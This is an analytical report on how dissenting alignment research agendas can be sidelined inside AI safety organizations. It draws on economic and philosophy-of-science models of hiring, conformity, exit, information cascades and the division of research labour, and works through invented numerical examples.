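# How Dissenting Research Directions Are Suppressed Inside AI Safety Organizations

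## What counts as suppressing a research direction

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even once it becomes more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how to do this, so they pursue different research directions, or agendas, each with its own account of the problem and of what would count as progress. An organization with twenty researchers can follow a few of these at most. It has to turn down the rest without proof that they would fail, because there is no agreed way to measure progress on alignment.

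Other branches of machine learning mostly avoid this problem. Architecture researchers try to lower perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts text) for a given amount of computing power, and researchers who work on speed try to get more output per second. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks (2025) contrasted these fields with his own, where researchers cannot tell which approaches are working and so argue about it. He wrote that one result is that a small group of thought leaders in effect guides the field, and that they might be wrong, especially since they do not all agree.

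*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by the UK AI Security Institute researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), explains why the measure is missing. What matters is whether a powerful AI takes harmful actions once in use, and nobody can safely test that. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the proxies imply. The paper classes these judgements as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because no clear criteria exist for doing them well and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. It puts the allocation of resources between research directions in the same class. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that a luminiferous aether carried light, and experiments eventually corrected them, but in alignment the experiment that corrects a mistake could be a catastrophe.

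Researchers also disagree about the target. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several ideals called alignment, including avoiding an AI takeover and having AI behave judiciously in society, and concludes that they lead to competing technical priorities. A benchmark would not settle this disagreement, since someone has to choose the benchmark. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that benchmarks give some research directions legitimacy and marginalize others. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told Marks that bad metrics are worse than none. Marks agreed with that, but he was defending one particular metric, the rate at which an automated investigator uncovers problems in a set of test models.

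### The directions and the organizations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agency, goals and reasoning are. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, describes the field as still lacking generally accepted concepts, theories or methods, with much of the work devoted to finding definitions. Prosaic alignment researchers instead try to align AI built with current machine-learning methods, without new theories of intelligence. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its answers, mostly belongs to prosaic alignment.

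Here, a safety organization is either an independent body whose main purpose is AI safety research or a safety team inside an AI company. The oldest independent one is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which was long the home of agent foundations. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had scaled back its alignment research ambitions as it re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and by December 2025 it listed two teams, communications and governance (MIRI, 2025). Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works mainly on AI control, which looks for ways to limit the damage an AI can do even if it is working against its developers. Paul Christiano started the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to do theoretical work on prosaic alignment. Connor Leahy and others founded Conjecture, a London company, in 2022, and interpretability was among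 its early interests.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and also employ safety researchers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has teams for alignment science and interpretability, and Google DeepMind has a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times. For example, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the seven members of a team it had created in 2024 to other teams. A safety team in a company competes with product work for compute (the processing power used for training and experiments), while at a small nonprofit the same founder may choose the agenda, do the hiring and raise the money.

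### Declining and suppressing

A research direction is suppressed when it loses people, resources, discussion or chances to publish for reasons other than a fair assessment of its merits, whether or not anyone intends it. Declining a direction after weighing it against others on stated grounds is prioritization.

The last clause makes this definition wider than the usual idea of suppression. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, has collected cases since 1979, many of them about critics of pesticides, nuclear power and fluoridation. Martin (1998), in *Advice for dissident scholars*, looks for two features: someone does something that threatens a powerful interest, and then an attack follows on the person or the work. Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, counts questioning priorities as dissent, along with challenging theories, so disputes over research agendas fall within his subject.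 But an agenda can lose support without any attack. Martin also observes that people who attack dissenters sincerely believe they are doing the right thing, so intent is a poor test of suppression. The drawback of the wider definition is that anyone whose proposal lost can claim to have been suppressed.

A research direction can lose ground without anybody refuting it. An organization can hire for agreement, so that few people who favour another direction join. Those who do join may self-censor, withholding a view or proposal because they expect to be worse off for raising it. They may also quit, and each departure leaves one fewer person to argue for the direction. The economist Albert Hirschman called arguing inside an organization "voice" and quitting it "exit". Leaders can also tolerate a direction in principle but give it no staff or compute.

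The remaining mechanism operates across the whole community. No researcher has time to form an inside view (a judgement based on their own model of how something works) on every agenda, so people defer to others, adopting their conclusions without checking the reasons for them. If people choose one after another and can see earlier choices, this can start an information cascade, in which people rationally copy those choices and ignore their own evidence, so their agreement adds no information.

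Two arguments can strengthen any of these. The first is urgency, based on short timelines, the belief that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. If it will, a five-year agenda wastes compute, a month of debate is a serious delay, and a new hire needs to be useful on the existing project almost immediately. The second is that an idea is an infohazard, which in this field usually means an idea thought dangerous to spread because it could speed up AI development. This argument reflects the worry about capabilities spillover, where safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason to leave work unpublished, keep it from colleagues, and avoid hiring people who might disclose it.

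Either argument may be correct in a given case, but acting on it removes some of the evidence that would show whether it was. A team that skips exploration because time is short will not find out what the exploration would have produced, and outsiders cannot check a danger that nobody will describe.

### Four tests

Health services have long had to refuse some requests without an agreed ranking of what matters most. The best-known answer is "accountability for reasonableness", a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for American managed-care organizations. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (Kieslich and Littlejohns, 2015) summarizes its premise as the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The framework sets four conditions. Decisions and their reasons must be accessible, the reasons must be relevant, those affected must be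 able to challenge the outcome, and someone must make sure that the other three conditions are met. Much of this carries over to research organizations, although they differ from health services and nobody has a right to have an agenda funded. Together with Martin's work, the framework suggests four questions to ask about a rejected direction.

1. Did those who decided assess the direction on criteria they had stated? The criteria have to apply to favoured projects as well. Martin's "double standard test" does this for people, by asking whether others with the same record received the same treatment.
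2. Could the relevant information reach those who decided? A leader can weigh scrupulously everything on the desk and still be unfair to a direction, if staff with evidence in its favour have kept quiet or a secrecy rule has stopped them from sharing it.
3. Did its proponents pay a personal cost for arguing? Losing the argument does not count. A worse performance review, a lost role or a reputation for being difficult does.
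4. Would new evidence have reopened the decision? *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital*, which applied the Daniels and Sabin framework to a surgical technique, describes the condition about challenges as including a chance to revise decisions "on the basis of new information". The practical version is to ask a leader in advance what result would change the answer.

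The question about criteria is the easiest to game. According to Kieslich and Littlejohns, critics of the health framework object that it gives decision-makers no guidance for telling relevant grounds from irrelevant ones. The same problem applies here. "It does not fit our picture of how AI will develop" may be a real criterion, or it may just restate the conclusion in dispute. Kieslich and Littlejohns add that an authority could meet every condition and the people affected might still distrust it. Passing the tests shows that a refusal was fair, but the refusal may still have been wrong.

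In an invented example, a nonprofit has fourteen researchers, all working on interpretability. One of them, Dana, asks for two colleagues and six months to develop a mathematical theory of how goals form during training. The founder refuses, explaining in writing that the organization backs work that could change how companies train their models within two years, and that her project could not.

The founder's stated criterion is sensible, although his own favourite project would not meet it either. The problem is that he is missing information. Two colleagues had run a small experiment that supported Dana's idea, but they never mentioned it because he had once said over lunch that the whole topic was a distraction. He penalises Dana modestly, leaving her salary and review unaffected but no longer inviting her to planning meetings. When she asks what would change his mind, he names a specific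 result close to what her colleagues have already found.

By the definition above, this is suppression, though it is mild and unplanned. It would be prioritization if the founder had seen the experiment and found it weak, if he held his own project to the two-year rule, and if Dana still came to the meetings. The organization would still have refused her proposal, and the theory would go just as unexplored. An outsider who knew only about the refusal could not tell the two cases apart.

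### The case for a narrow agenda

A founder could fairly object that to pass these tests, a small organization would have to behave like a funding agency. Deep work is slow at first and gets faster with practice. In the discussion under his post, Marks estimated that one model, built to test whether auditors could find its hidden objective, had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and guessed that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. A group that changed agendas after the first model would have spent those months without benefiting from the later speed, and a group of a dozen people has little capacity to do that twice.

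People with conviction can also pursue ideas that would lose a vote. Ngo argued against Marks that the best science produces new theories that can't be compared numerically with the old ones, and that attempts to make science more consensus-backed weaken people's ability to disagree with existing frameworks. He was content for junior researchers to disagree with each other and pursue different bets. On this view, pluralism belongs in the field as a whole, and each organization can be as single-minded as it likes. AI control looks like a success for this approach. Redwood Research says that it introduced the area and has kept pushing it forward, and its blog lists AI companies and other researchers who have since built on the work.

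This seems right as a defence of saying no. A researcher who wants to do agent foundations at an interpretability lab has no complaint merely because the lab does interpretability. But the argument assumes that a direction one organization declines can find people and money at another, which holds only if the organizations choose independently. If the same few thought leaders shape the hiring, the funding and the advice to newcomers, ten narrow organizations may all exclude the same directions. A direction pursued mainly at one organization also depends on that organization's strategy, as agent foundations did when MIRI changed course. And a founder's conviction doesn't excuse ignoring objections or making people suffer for raising them, because a founder can avoid both and still refuse to change the agenda.

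### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show that, under certain assumptions, well-meaning people following reasonable rules would end up suppressing good ideas, but not whether a particular organization meets those assumptions. Experiments can isolate causes, for instance by testing whether a boss's presence makes people hold back, but results from a company or classroom may not carry over to a small research group with a shared mission. Hiring documents and secrecy policies record what an organization asked for, which may differ from what its staff did.

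First-person accounts are the only direct evidence of self-censorship, but they come from people who chose to write, and each gives one side. Departures and budget decisions leave firmer evidence, such as a date, a headcount or a promise of compute, though nearly all of them have several possible explanations. Surveys and funding data can show that a field has concentrated on a few directions, which would also happen if those directions were the best. Cases where dissent succeeded show that an organization could change its mind, but they are a poor sample because a direction that disappeared early leaves little to study.

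Martin says that "there is never a final proof" of suppression, and that in most of the quieter cases, such as a failed application or a rejected paper, the real reason is impossible to know. Besides applying the double standard test, he recommends looking for a pattern across many cases. This is harder in AI safety than it was with pesticides because the field has few organizations, most of them are young, and the people who could compare rejections often work for the organization that made them.

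## Models of hiring, agreement and exit inside an organization

Economists and psychologists have worked out several ways a research direction can disappear from an organization without anyone deciding against it. They mostly wrote about ordinary companies, and the people in their models behave sensibly and usually mean well.

### Who joins

In Eric Van den Steen's economic models of organizations, people start from different beliefs, so two of them can look at the same facts, know that they disagree, and each still think the other is wrong. Economists usually assume instead that people who disagree have seen different evidence, and would agree if they shared it all. Van den Steen's approach reasonably describes researchers choosing between alignment agendas, who have no agreed measure to settle the matter.

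Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, considers a manager with a strong belief about what the firm should do. Job-seekers who share the belief expect the firm to do well and the manager to back the kinds of projects they would propose. Those who think the manager is wrong expect neither, so they value the same job at the same salary less. The manager therefore ends up with like-minded staff through sorting in the labour market, without changing anyone's mind.

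A manager's strong conviction can help an organization. Someone starting a year-long project wants to know that the manager will still support it in month eleven, and colleagues who share a picture of the goal need less time to coordinate. Van den Steen calls this kind of conviction "vision" and shows that a firm can benefit from choosing managers who have it. But the benefit comes from the strength of the belief, so a founder who is firmly mistaken can also provide it.

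*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) describes two more ways that people in an organization come to agree, often without anyone intending it. The first is screening. A manager can't supervise everything, so she wants employees who share her beliefs, because she expects them to make what she considers the right decisions on their own. The second is joint learning. The manager decides what the firm tries, so everyone there learns from the same experience. For example, an organization that has run forty interpretability experiments and no agent foundations projects has learned a lot about interpretability but nothing about agent foundations.

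The model predicts that the people who matter most to a firm will agree with each other more than the rest of the staff do. It also predicts more agreement in firms that have lasted and done well, if the manager has strong views and leaves big decisions to the staff. The culture can persist as people come and go. Van den Steen warns against assuming that a strong culture made a firm successful, because success may have produced the culture.

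His final result is that firms end up too homogeneous from an outsider's point of view. A manager who is certain of agenda A believes that each like-minded hire will be right more often. An outsider who gives A and its rival even odds expects easier cooperation from such hires but no gain in accuracy, and so would stop hiring for agreement sooner.

Much of this fits a small alignment group. The founder usually has strong views, researchers make many decisions unsupervised, and some of them could earn more elsewhere, so they need to believe in the work. The labour market fits less well, because sorting requires several employers with different beliefs. If only organizations that favour A are hiring, a researcher who favours B may take the job anyway and keep his opinion to himself.

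The psychologist Benjamin Schneider reached a similar conclusion in 1987, without equations, in *The people make the place*. He called the process attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that seem congenial, the organizations choose applicants who fit, and those who don't fit leave. Schneider traced the result to founders, whose goals determine who finds the place congenial. AURA Lab's *Attraction Selection Attrition Framework*, a university summary, describes the model as an explanation of why workplaces feel distinctive and self-perpetuating. It extends the idea to remote teams and online communities, where people who don't fit may quietly log off.

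Similar people tend to get on well, which helps a new organization through its first years. Schneider worried that later, when circumstances change, everyone there would tend to respond in the same way. His account is mainly about personality and values, so it covers research agendas only to the extent that people hold them like values. Some alignment researchers probably do, since they chose their employer for its agenda.

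### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, two hundred researchers apply to a nonprofit whose founder favours agenda A. Half of them believe in A and half in a rival agenda, B. The A-believers pass the interview 60% of the time and the B-believers 30%. Everyone who passes gets an offer, and 80% of the A-believers accept, but only 20% of the B-believers do. The nonprofit then stops hiring, and each year 10% of its A-believers and 30% of its B-believers leave. The fractional headcounts in the last two rows are averages.

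| Stage | A-believers | B-believers | Share who believe in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Pass the interview | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Accept the offer | 48 | 6 | 89% |
| Still there after one year | 43.2 | 4.2 | 91% |
| Still there after two years | 38.9 | 2.9 | 93% |

The 93% is easier to explain using odds. The interview doubles the odds in favour of A, and the applicants' own choices multiply them by four, which makes them eight to one. Each year of departures then multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Even with perfectly neutral interviews, 80% of the nonprofit's intake would believe in A. If it resumed its old hiring process with a steady intake from the same pool, the share of A-believers would eventually settle at 96%, because the average B-believer stays only a third as long as the average A-believer.

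The table doesn't show whether anyone suppressed B, though nobody in this example silenced anyone. The lower pass rate is suppression if the interviewers marked candidates down for believing in B without weighing the case for it, but ordinary prioritization if they tested a skill that the work requires and B-believers more often lacked it. The low acceptance rate is the applicants' own choice, although they may have heard that B-believers have a hard time at the organization.

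Either way, a visitor who polls the staff after two years will find about thirteen people in favour of A for every one in favour of B, and could easily take this for strong evidence. But nothing in the example makes A the better agenda, and nobody changed their mind. (An information cascade can create a similar false impression across a whole community, by copying rather than by sorting.)

### What staff tell a leader who grades them

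The few B-believers who do join could still argue for B. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why they might not. A firm employs a worker to find something out, such as whether a project is worth funding. This takes effort, so the firm wants to reward good work, but it has no objective record of the right answer. It can only compare the worker's report with the manager's own impression, so it pays more when the two are close. Because the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, this gives the worker a reason to shade the report towards it.

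A simplified version of the model shows how much shading to expect. Suppose the worker's estimate and the manager's estimate each differ from the truth by a random error, with variances W and M. The worker has also picked up a hint about the manager's estimate, perhaps from remarks in meetings, and this hint is off by an error with variance H. If pay depends on matching the manager, the worker's best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and the hint. (This assumes normally distributed errors and no other information about the answer.) The weight on the hint is

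(W + M) / (W + M + H).

When the three errors are equally large, the weight is two thirds, so the report is mostly the manager's opinion. When the worker knows exactly what the manager thinks, H is zero, the weight is one, and the report contains nothing new. Only a worker with no idea of the manager's view reports her own estimate unchanged. A shrewd manager will discount the report, but she can't recover the worker's estimate from it because she doesn't know what hint the worker had.

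Stronger incentives therefore make workers try harder but report less honestly. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to avoid incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. Paying for agreement is still useful in this model because it gets the worker to investigate at all. It does the most harm when the worker has found something the manager would not have guessed.

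The model assumes that the firm has no objective measure of the work, which is truer of alignment research than of most businesses. A junior researcher who needs the founder's reference is in roughly the same position as the worker in the model, even if nobody pays her a bonus for agreeing. If the founder has written publicly for years about which agendas are hopeless, the researcher also has a very precise hint of the founder's opinion.

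However, the worker in Prendergast's model cares about pay and effort, while many alignment researchers also care a great deal about whether the answer is right, which should make them more honest than the model predicts. The trade-off may also be avoidable. *"Yes Men", Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), a follow-up paper, finds that a suitably designed contract can still achieve the best outcome, though a nonprofit of fifteen people would probably struggle to design one.

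Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected from a free-market position that companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which gets no such automatic feedback. This may overstate how reliably companies are corrected, since some survive bad management for a long time. Even if Block is right about companies, the argument suggests that a research nonprofit is poorly protected from yes-men, because it has no customers to lose and its funders may rely on the judgement of the same founder whom the staff are trying to match.

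Pressure to agree can also come from colleagues. The working paper *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) analyses why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, and how an organization's norms can differ from what its members think. For example, this could happen if people prefer colleagues who think as they do, since criticizing a deviation is an easy way to appear like-minded. Li and Van den Steen find that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. A well-known safety team with far more applicants than posts is attractive in this sense. Half its members could privately find a rejected agenda promising and still roll their eyes when a newcomer brings it up, each taking the others' reaction as sincere.

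### Leaving instead of arguing

Someone who can't change the agenda by arguing can leave. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treats exit and voice as two ways for management to find out that something is wrong. When people exit, the organization loses revenue or members, which pushes management to look for the fault. When people use voice, they complain to management, to an authority above it, or to anyone who will listen.

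Economists tended to favour exit because it makes competition work. But Hirschman wrote that voice can be "fatally weakened" when an organization's most valuable members leave. The people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they would have argued hardest. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which went on performing badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers most likely to protest had already switched to the road, and the railway could survive on public money without them.

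Management also learns less from exit than from voice. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an article on Hirschman's ideas, describes exit as an ambiguous signal that may not reveal what people were unhappy about, while voice is "rich in information". A founder who reads in a resignation email that someone is "excited about a new opportunity" doesn't learn that the group's main theory has a flaw. People who use voice also deny an organization what the article calls the "easy and inviting option" of getting rid of its most demanding customers. Some leaders may welcome that option because it removes their critics.

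Loyal members of an organization put off leaving and try harder to change it from inside. In a mission-driven group, though, people can be loyal to the mission without being loyal to the organization. Managers like to see applicants who are devoted to reducing the risks of AI, but that devotion can make it easier for a researcher to leave. If she has no special attachment to her employer, she can move to a better project with a clear conscience.

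Hirschman's original assumptions about how hard it is to leave or speak up may also not hold in research organizations. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he noted that he had treated exit as generally easy unless loyalty was present, and voice as typically demanding time and effort. He went on to describe situations in which that effort becomes a benefit. Research may be one of them, since many researchers enjoy arguing about ideas and regard it as part of the job. Leaving can be hard in a field with few employers, particularly for someone whose visa depends on the job. Both considerations favour voice, so a group whose dissenters leave anyway might want to ask what they lose by arguing there.

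The agreement left after departures has some value, because the remaining staff spend less time reopening old questions. A B-believer who moves to an organization working on B is also not lost to the field. But departures also do damage. In the invented nonprofit, six B-believers could run a small project together and check each other's work. After two years about three remain, which is probably too few to do this, and the founder has heard half as many arguments for B as he might have.

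### When disagreement improves the choice

In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) offer a reason for an organization to want dissenters that doesn't depend on the dissenters being right. They model a two-person hierarchy in which a decision maker, who has information about which project is better, chooses a project, and an implementer, who may not have that information, carries it out. Both have personal preferences among the projects, and success requires both a good choice and real effort in carrying it out. The implementer can't choose the project but can work less hard on it, which Landier and colleagues called "passive resistance" in a 2005 version of the paper.

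Suppose a founder likes agenda A twice as much as agenda B. The two are initially equally likely to be right, but new evidence then favours B. Her staff see only which agenda she picks, and they work harder on agendas they like and on agendas they expect to succeed. In a simple version of the model, the founder follows the evidence only if the odds that it is correct are at least as high as the ratio of her liking for A to her liking for B, multiplied by the same ratio for her staff.

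If the staff share her preference exactly, the product is four, and she will stick with A unless the evidence for B is at least 80% reliable. If the staff like B twice as much as A, the product is one, and any evidence better than a coin toss is enough to change her mind. The disagreement gives her no new information, but she loses more by ignoring the information she already had, because her staff would put much less work into A.

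Dissent makes a leader's decisions more believable. If she chooses A when her staff prefer B, they can infer that the evidence favoured A, since otherwise she would have taken the easier course and chosen B. If they all preferred A, they couldn't infer this, because she might have chosen it whatever the evidence showed.

The drawback of disagreement is lower motivation, since people work less hard on projects they dislike. If the evidence is too poor to guide the choice of project well, a like-minded team will do better because it puts its full effort into whatever the founder picks. So the model favours agreement when carrying out the project is harder than choosing it, and disagreement when choosing is harder. Alignment research is often difficult to carry out, but choosing an agenda seems at least as hard, and a team that works very efficiently on the wrong one may have little to show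 for it. One could reply that the evidence for and against agendas is poor, and that the model favours agreement in that case. This seems to be the best defence of me-too-ism, but it only holds while the evidence stays poor, and a group could fail to notice when it improves.

In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) looked for the effect in company data. They counted a top executive as independent if he joined before the current chief executive was appointed. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. This is a correlation, and it may arise because badly run firms lose their experienced executives. But by this measure, a group still led by its founder has almost no independent staff, since hardly anyone can have joined before the founder.

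Landier and colleagues' model fits a small research group in one respect, because the founder can't do all the work herself and researchers put less into projects they think are pointless. It fits less well in that its decision maker is the informed one, while a researcher who has spent two years on an agenda often knows more about it than the founder does. She has to rely on what he tells her, which brings back Prendergast's problem. The implementer in the model also stays in the job, whereas a researcher has influence only as long as the founder needs him. If she can replace him within a month with someone who already believes in A, his reluctance matters very little to her.

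This model can be combined with Van den Steen's. A group could have a founder with firm views, who gives it direction, and a few people who don't share those views and whom she can't easily replace. Ordinary hiring is unlikely to bring in such people. At the invented nonprofit, only one hire in nine believed in B, and those who believed in B left at three times the rate of everyone else.

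## Models of deference across a research community

Researchers who believe in B and leave the hypothetical nonprofit can continue their work if another organization has chosen B. That depends on the rest of the field, where researchers and organizations watch what others choose before making their own choices. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled communities like this. In their models, good directions can disappear even though hardly anyone flatters a boss or punishes a critic.

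### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model of an information cascade, in which people rationally copy others. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), written independently, also shows that such copying can leave a group worse off than it could be.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between agendas A and B. One is right, and at the start each is equally likely to be. Each researcher has independent private evidence, perhaps from a month of reading or a small experiment, that points to the right agenda with probability p > 1/2. Researchers can see what earlier people chose but not their evidence, and anyone who finds the two agendas equally likely to be right flips a coin. Say that A is right.

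1. The first researcher follows her evidence, so she chooses A with probability p.
2. The second can infer the first one's evidence from her choice. If his own agrees, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If the first two both chose A, the third chooses A even when her own evidence favours B. The first researcher certainly had evidence for A, and the second probably did. At p = 0.7, this leaves the third with odds of about 1.3 to 1 on A after she has counted her own evidence against it.
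4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have chosen A regardless, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him.

If the first two choose differently, their evidence cancels exactly and the third researcher starts afresh. The first two both choose A with probability p × (p + (1 − p)/2), which simplifies to p(p + 1)/2. They split with probability p(1 − p). Since each split gives the next pair the same chances again, the probability that the community ends in the right cascade is

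p(p + 1)/2 × (1 + p(1 − p) + [p(1 − p)]² + …) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7, the chance that a cascade eventually forms on A is about 75%. After only two researchers, there is a 59.5% chance that a cascade on A has begun and a 19.5% chance that one on B has. After ten, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.04%. Everyone who arrives after a cascade begins copies the earlier choices, so this chance stays at about 75% whether the field has fifty people or fifty thousand.

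The table compares this with what researchers could achieve by showing each other their evidence and going with the majority.

| One researcher's evidence is right | Community that sees only choices | Three researchers who pool evidence | 101 researchers who pool evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

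Three people who compare notes do better than an entire community of people who watch each other's choices.

### When the best-informed choose first

In AI safety, the first to choose are often a few organizations and funders, who probably know more than a newcomer does. Their better knowledge makes the problem worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person copies her regardless of his own evidence, and so does everyone after him.

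For example, a slightly less accurate first organization can make the field much more accurate. If the first organization is right 71% of the time and every later one 70%, the later ones never use their own evidence, so the field is right 71% of the time. If the first is right only 69% of the time, the second trusts its own evidence slightly more than the first's. Its choice then reveals what it knew, later organizations can learn from it, and the field has an 80% chance of ending up right.

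A newcomer who sees three respected organizations working on A and none on B may count three independent expert opinions, even if the second and third organizations just followed the first. She can't tell from a list of grants or job adverts, which show what was chosen but not the evidence behind the choice. If people could see the evidence too, a long enough run of findings in favour of B would eventually lead the field to favour B, even if the researchers who made those findings had gone to work on A. A funder could help by explaining why it turned a direction down and what its own staff had said for it.

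Bikhchandani and colleagues add that it may be better for the least-informed people to choose first, although they doubt that this order would arise by itself. A single organization or panel could create this order by collecting written opinions from junior researchers before senior ones speak.

By this report's definition, a direction that loses its researchers to a mistaken cascade has been suppressed. Each person assessed it as fairly as they could, but the relevant information never reached the people deciding, so it would be odd to blame anyone in particular.

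Alignment researchers publish arguments as well as choosing jobs, which weakens the model. A field in which people read and check those arguments should do better than 75%. However, an argument only helps if the newcomer can assess it, and someone choosing a first agenda often can't. The model also assumes that researchers work entirely on A or entirely on B. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work showing that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. A researcher who spends a fifth of her time on B reveals some of her doubts about A, but most jobs are full-time on one agenda, so most researchers don't reveal their doubts this way.

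### Why cascades break, and why some don't

A cascade is fragile because it contains so little information. Even if a thousand researchers have joined A, their agreement may rest on the evidence of the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public finding can end a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than a single person's private evidence. Such a finding in favour of B makes the next researcher's own evidence matter again, but doesn't immediately send everyone to B.

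They also calculated how occasional public findings would affect the first thousand people. With p at 0.75 and no public findings, the community is in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one finding per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

Agendas with slow feedback supply few such findings. A mathematical theory of agency may take years to produce a result that an outsider can judge, and an agenda that yields one clear result every five years would take fifty years to produce ten. In the model, public findings arrive from outside, regardless of how many people have joined each side. In practice, findings about B mostly come from people who work on B, and a cascade on A leaves hardly anyone doing that work. A weak early finding can also do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a case in which noisy public information, released before anyone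 has chosen, leaves some people worse off because the first person's choice then reveals less of her own evidence.

A cascade's fragility also depends on people understanding that they are in one. A newcomer who thinks a thousand followers each judged independently won't be persuaded by one contrary result.

The model offers a rough way to tell deference from other causes of agreement. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that rests on punishing deviants, the benefits of doing what others do, or a wish to conform. Unlike a cascade, those kinds of agreement get sturdier as more people join. If a field keeps ignoring a direction after a clear result in its favour, deference alone is a poor explanation, and control over jobs and grants is worth examining.

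### Why everyone should not work on the best option

Suppose the researchers do share all their evidence and all correctly conclude that A is more promising. If each then works on A, nobody works on B. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Crystallography has the better chance, so every chemist rationally chooses it. But only model-building would have worked, so, Kitcher writes, "They are still working on the problem".

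The mathematics depends on diminishing returns. In one version, if n people work on an approach, it succeeds with probability

c(1 − e^(−kn)),

where c is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two approaches can't both succeed. With N people in total, the community does best by putting

N/2 + ln(c_A/c_B)/(2k)

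of them on A, and it should put some on B whenever ln(c_A/c_B) is less than kN. In words, the work should be divided if the community is large, if the approaches respond quickly to effort, or if their prospects are close.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of success with unlimited staff, B has only 20%, and k is 0.05, so an approach needs about 14 people to reach half its maximum chance. A field of 100 people does best with 61 on A and 39 on B, which gives it a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone works on A. But a field of 20 should put everyone on A, because splitting only helps in a field of more than about 22.

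This supports the earlier defence of narrow organizations, up to a point. A group of twenty would be right to ignore B if it were the only group in the field. But if the field consists of five such groups and each reasons this way, nobody works on B and the field gives up 14 percentage points. This could happen even if all the founders were fair-minded, well informed and correct about which agenda is better. Each would also pass the four tests for a fair refusal, which apply to one decision at a time.

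Ambition can partly solve the problem. Kitcher considers researchers who want only a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone working on the approach that succeeds. A crowded approach is then less attractive because more people share the chance of winning. With the numbers above, prize-seekers would settle at about 85 on A and 15 on B, and the community would succeed 70% of the time. This is worse than the best division but better than the high-minded chemists' result.

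The incentive fails when an approach needs a critical mass, because one person who moves to B achieves almost nothing there. Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, and he suggests that a community is more flexible when laboratory directors can take their staff with them. This counts in favour of strong-willed founders. An organization that commits fifteen people to an unfashionable agenda may do more for the field's diversity than fifteen individual dissenters, provided that different founders commit to different agendas.

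Kitcher assumes that everyone will recognize a correct answer when someone finds it, so a lone researcher can expect credit later if she is right. This part of the prize model fits alignment badly because, as Marks pointed out, alignment researchers can't yet tell which approaches are working. Until they can, the rewards are mostly jobs, grants and the good opinion of established people, which are easier to get by working on what those people favour. Newcomers who see only where the jobs are will crowd into A, even though a less crowded B would be a better use of their time. A funder is better placed to correct this than they are, because it can see how many people already work on each direction.

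### When bad luck ends a direction

In the cascade model, everyone gets some evidence automatically. In much of research, though, people learn about an approach only by working on it. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this can make sharing results a problem.

In his example, four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They initially put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two favour it, so only they test it. Each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and studying the old one reveals nothing about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake.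 When the new treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

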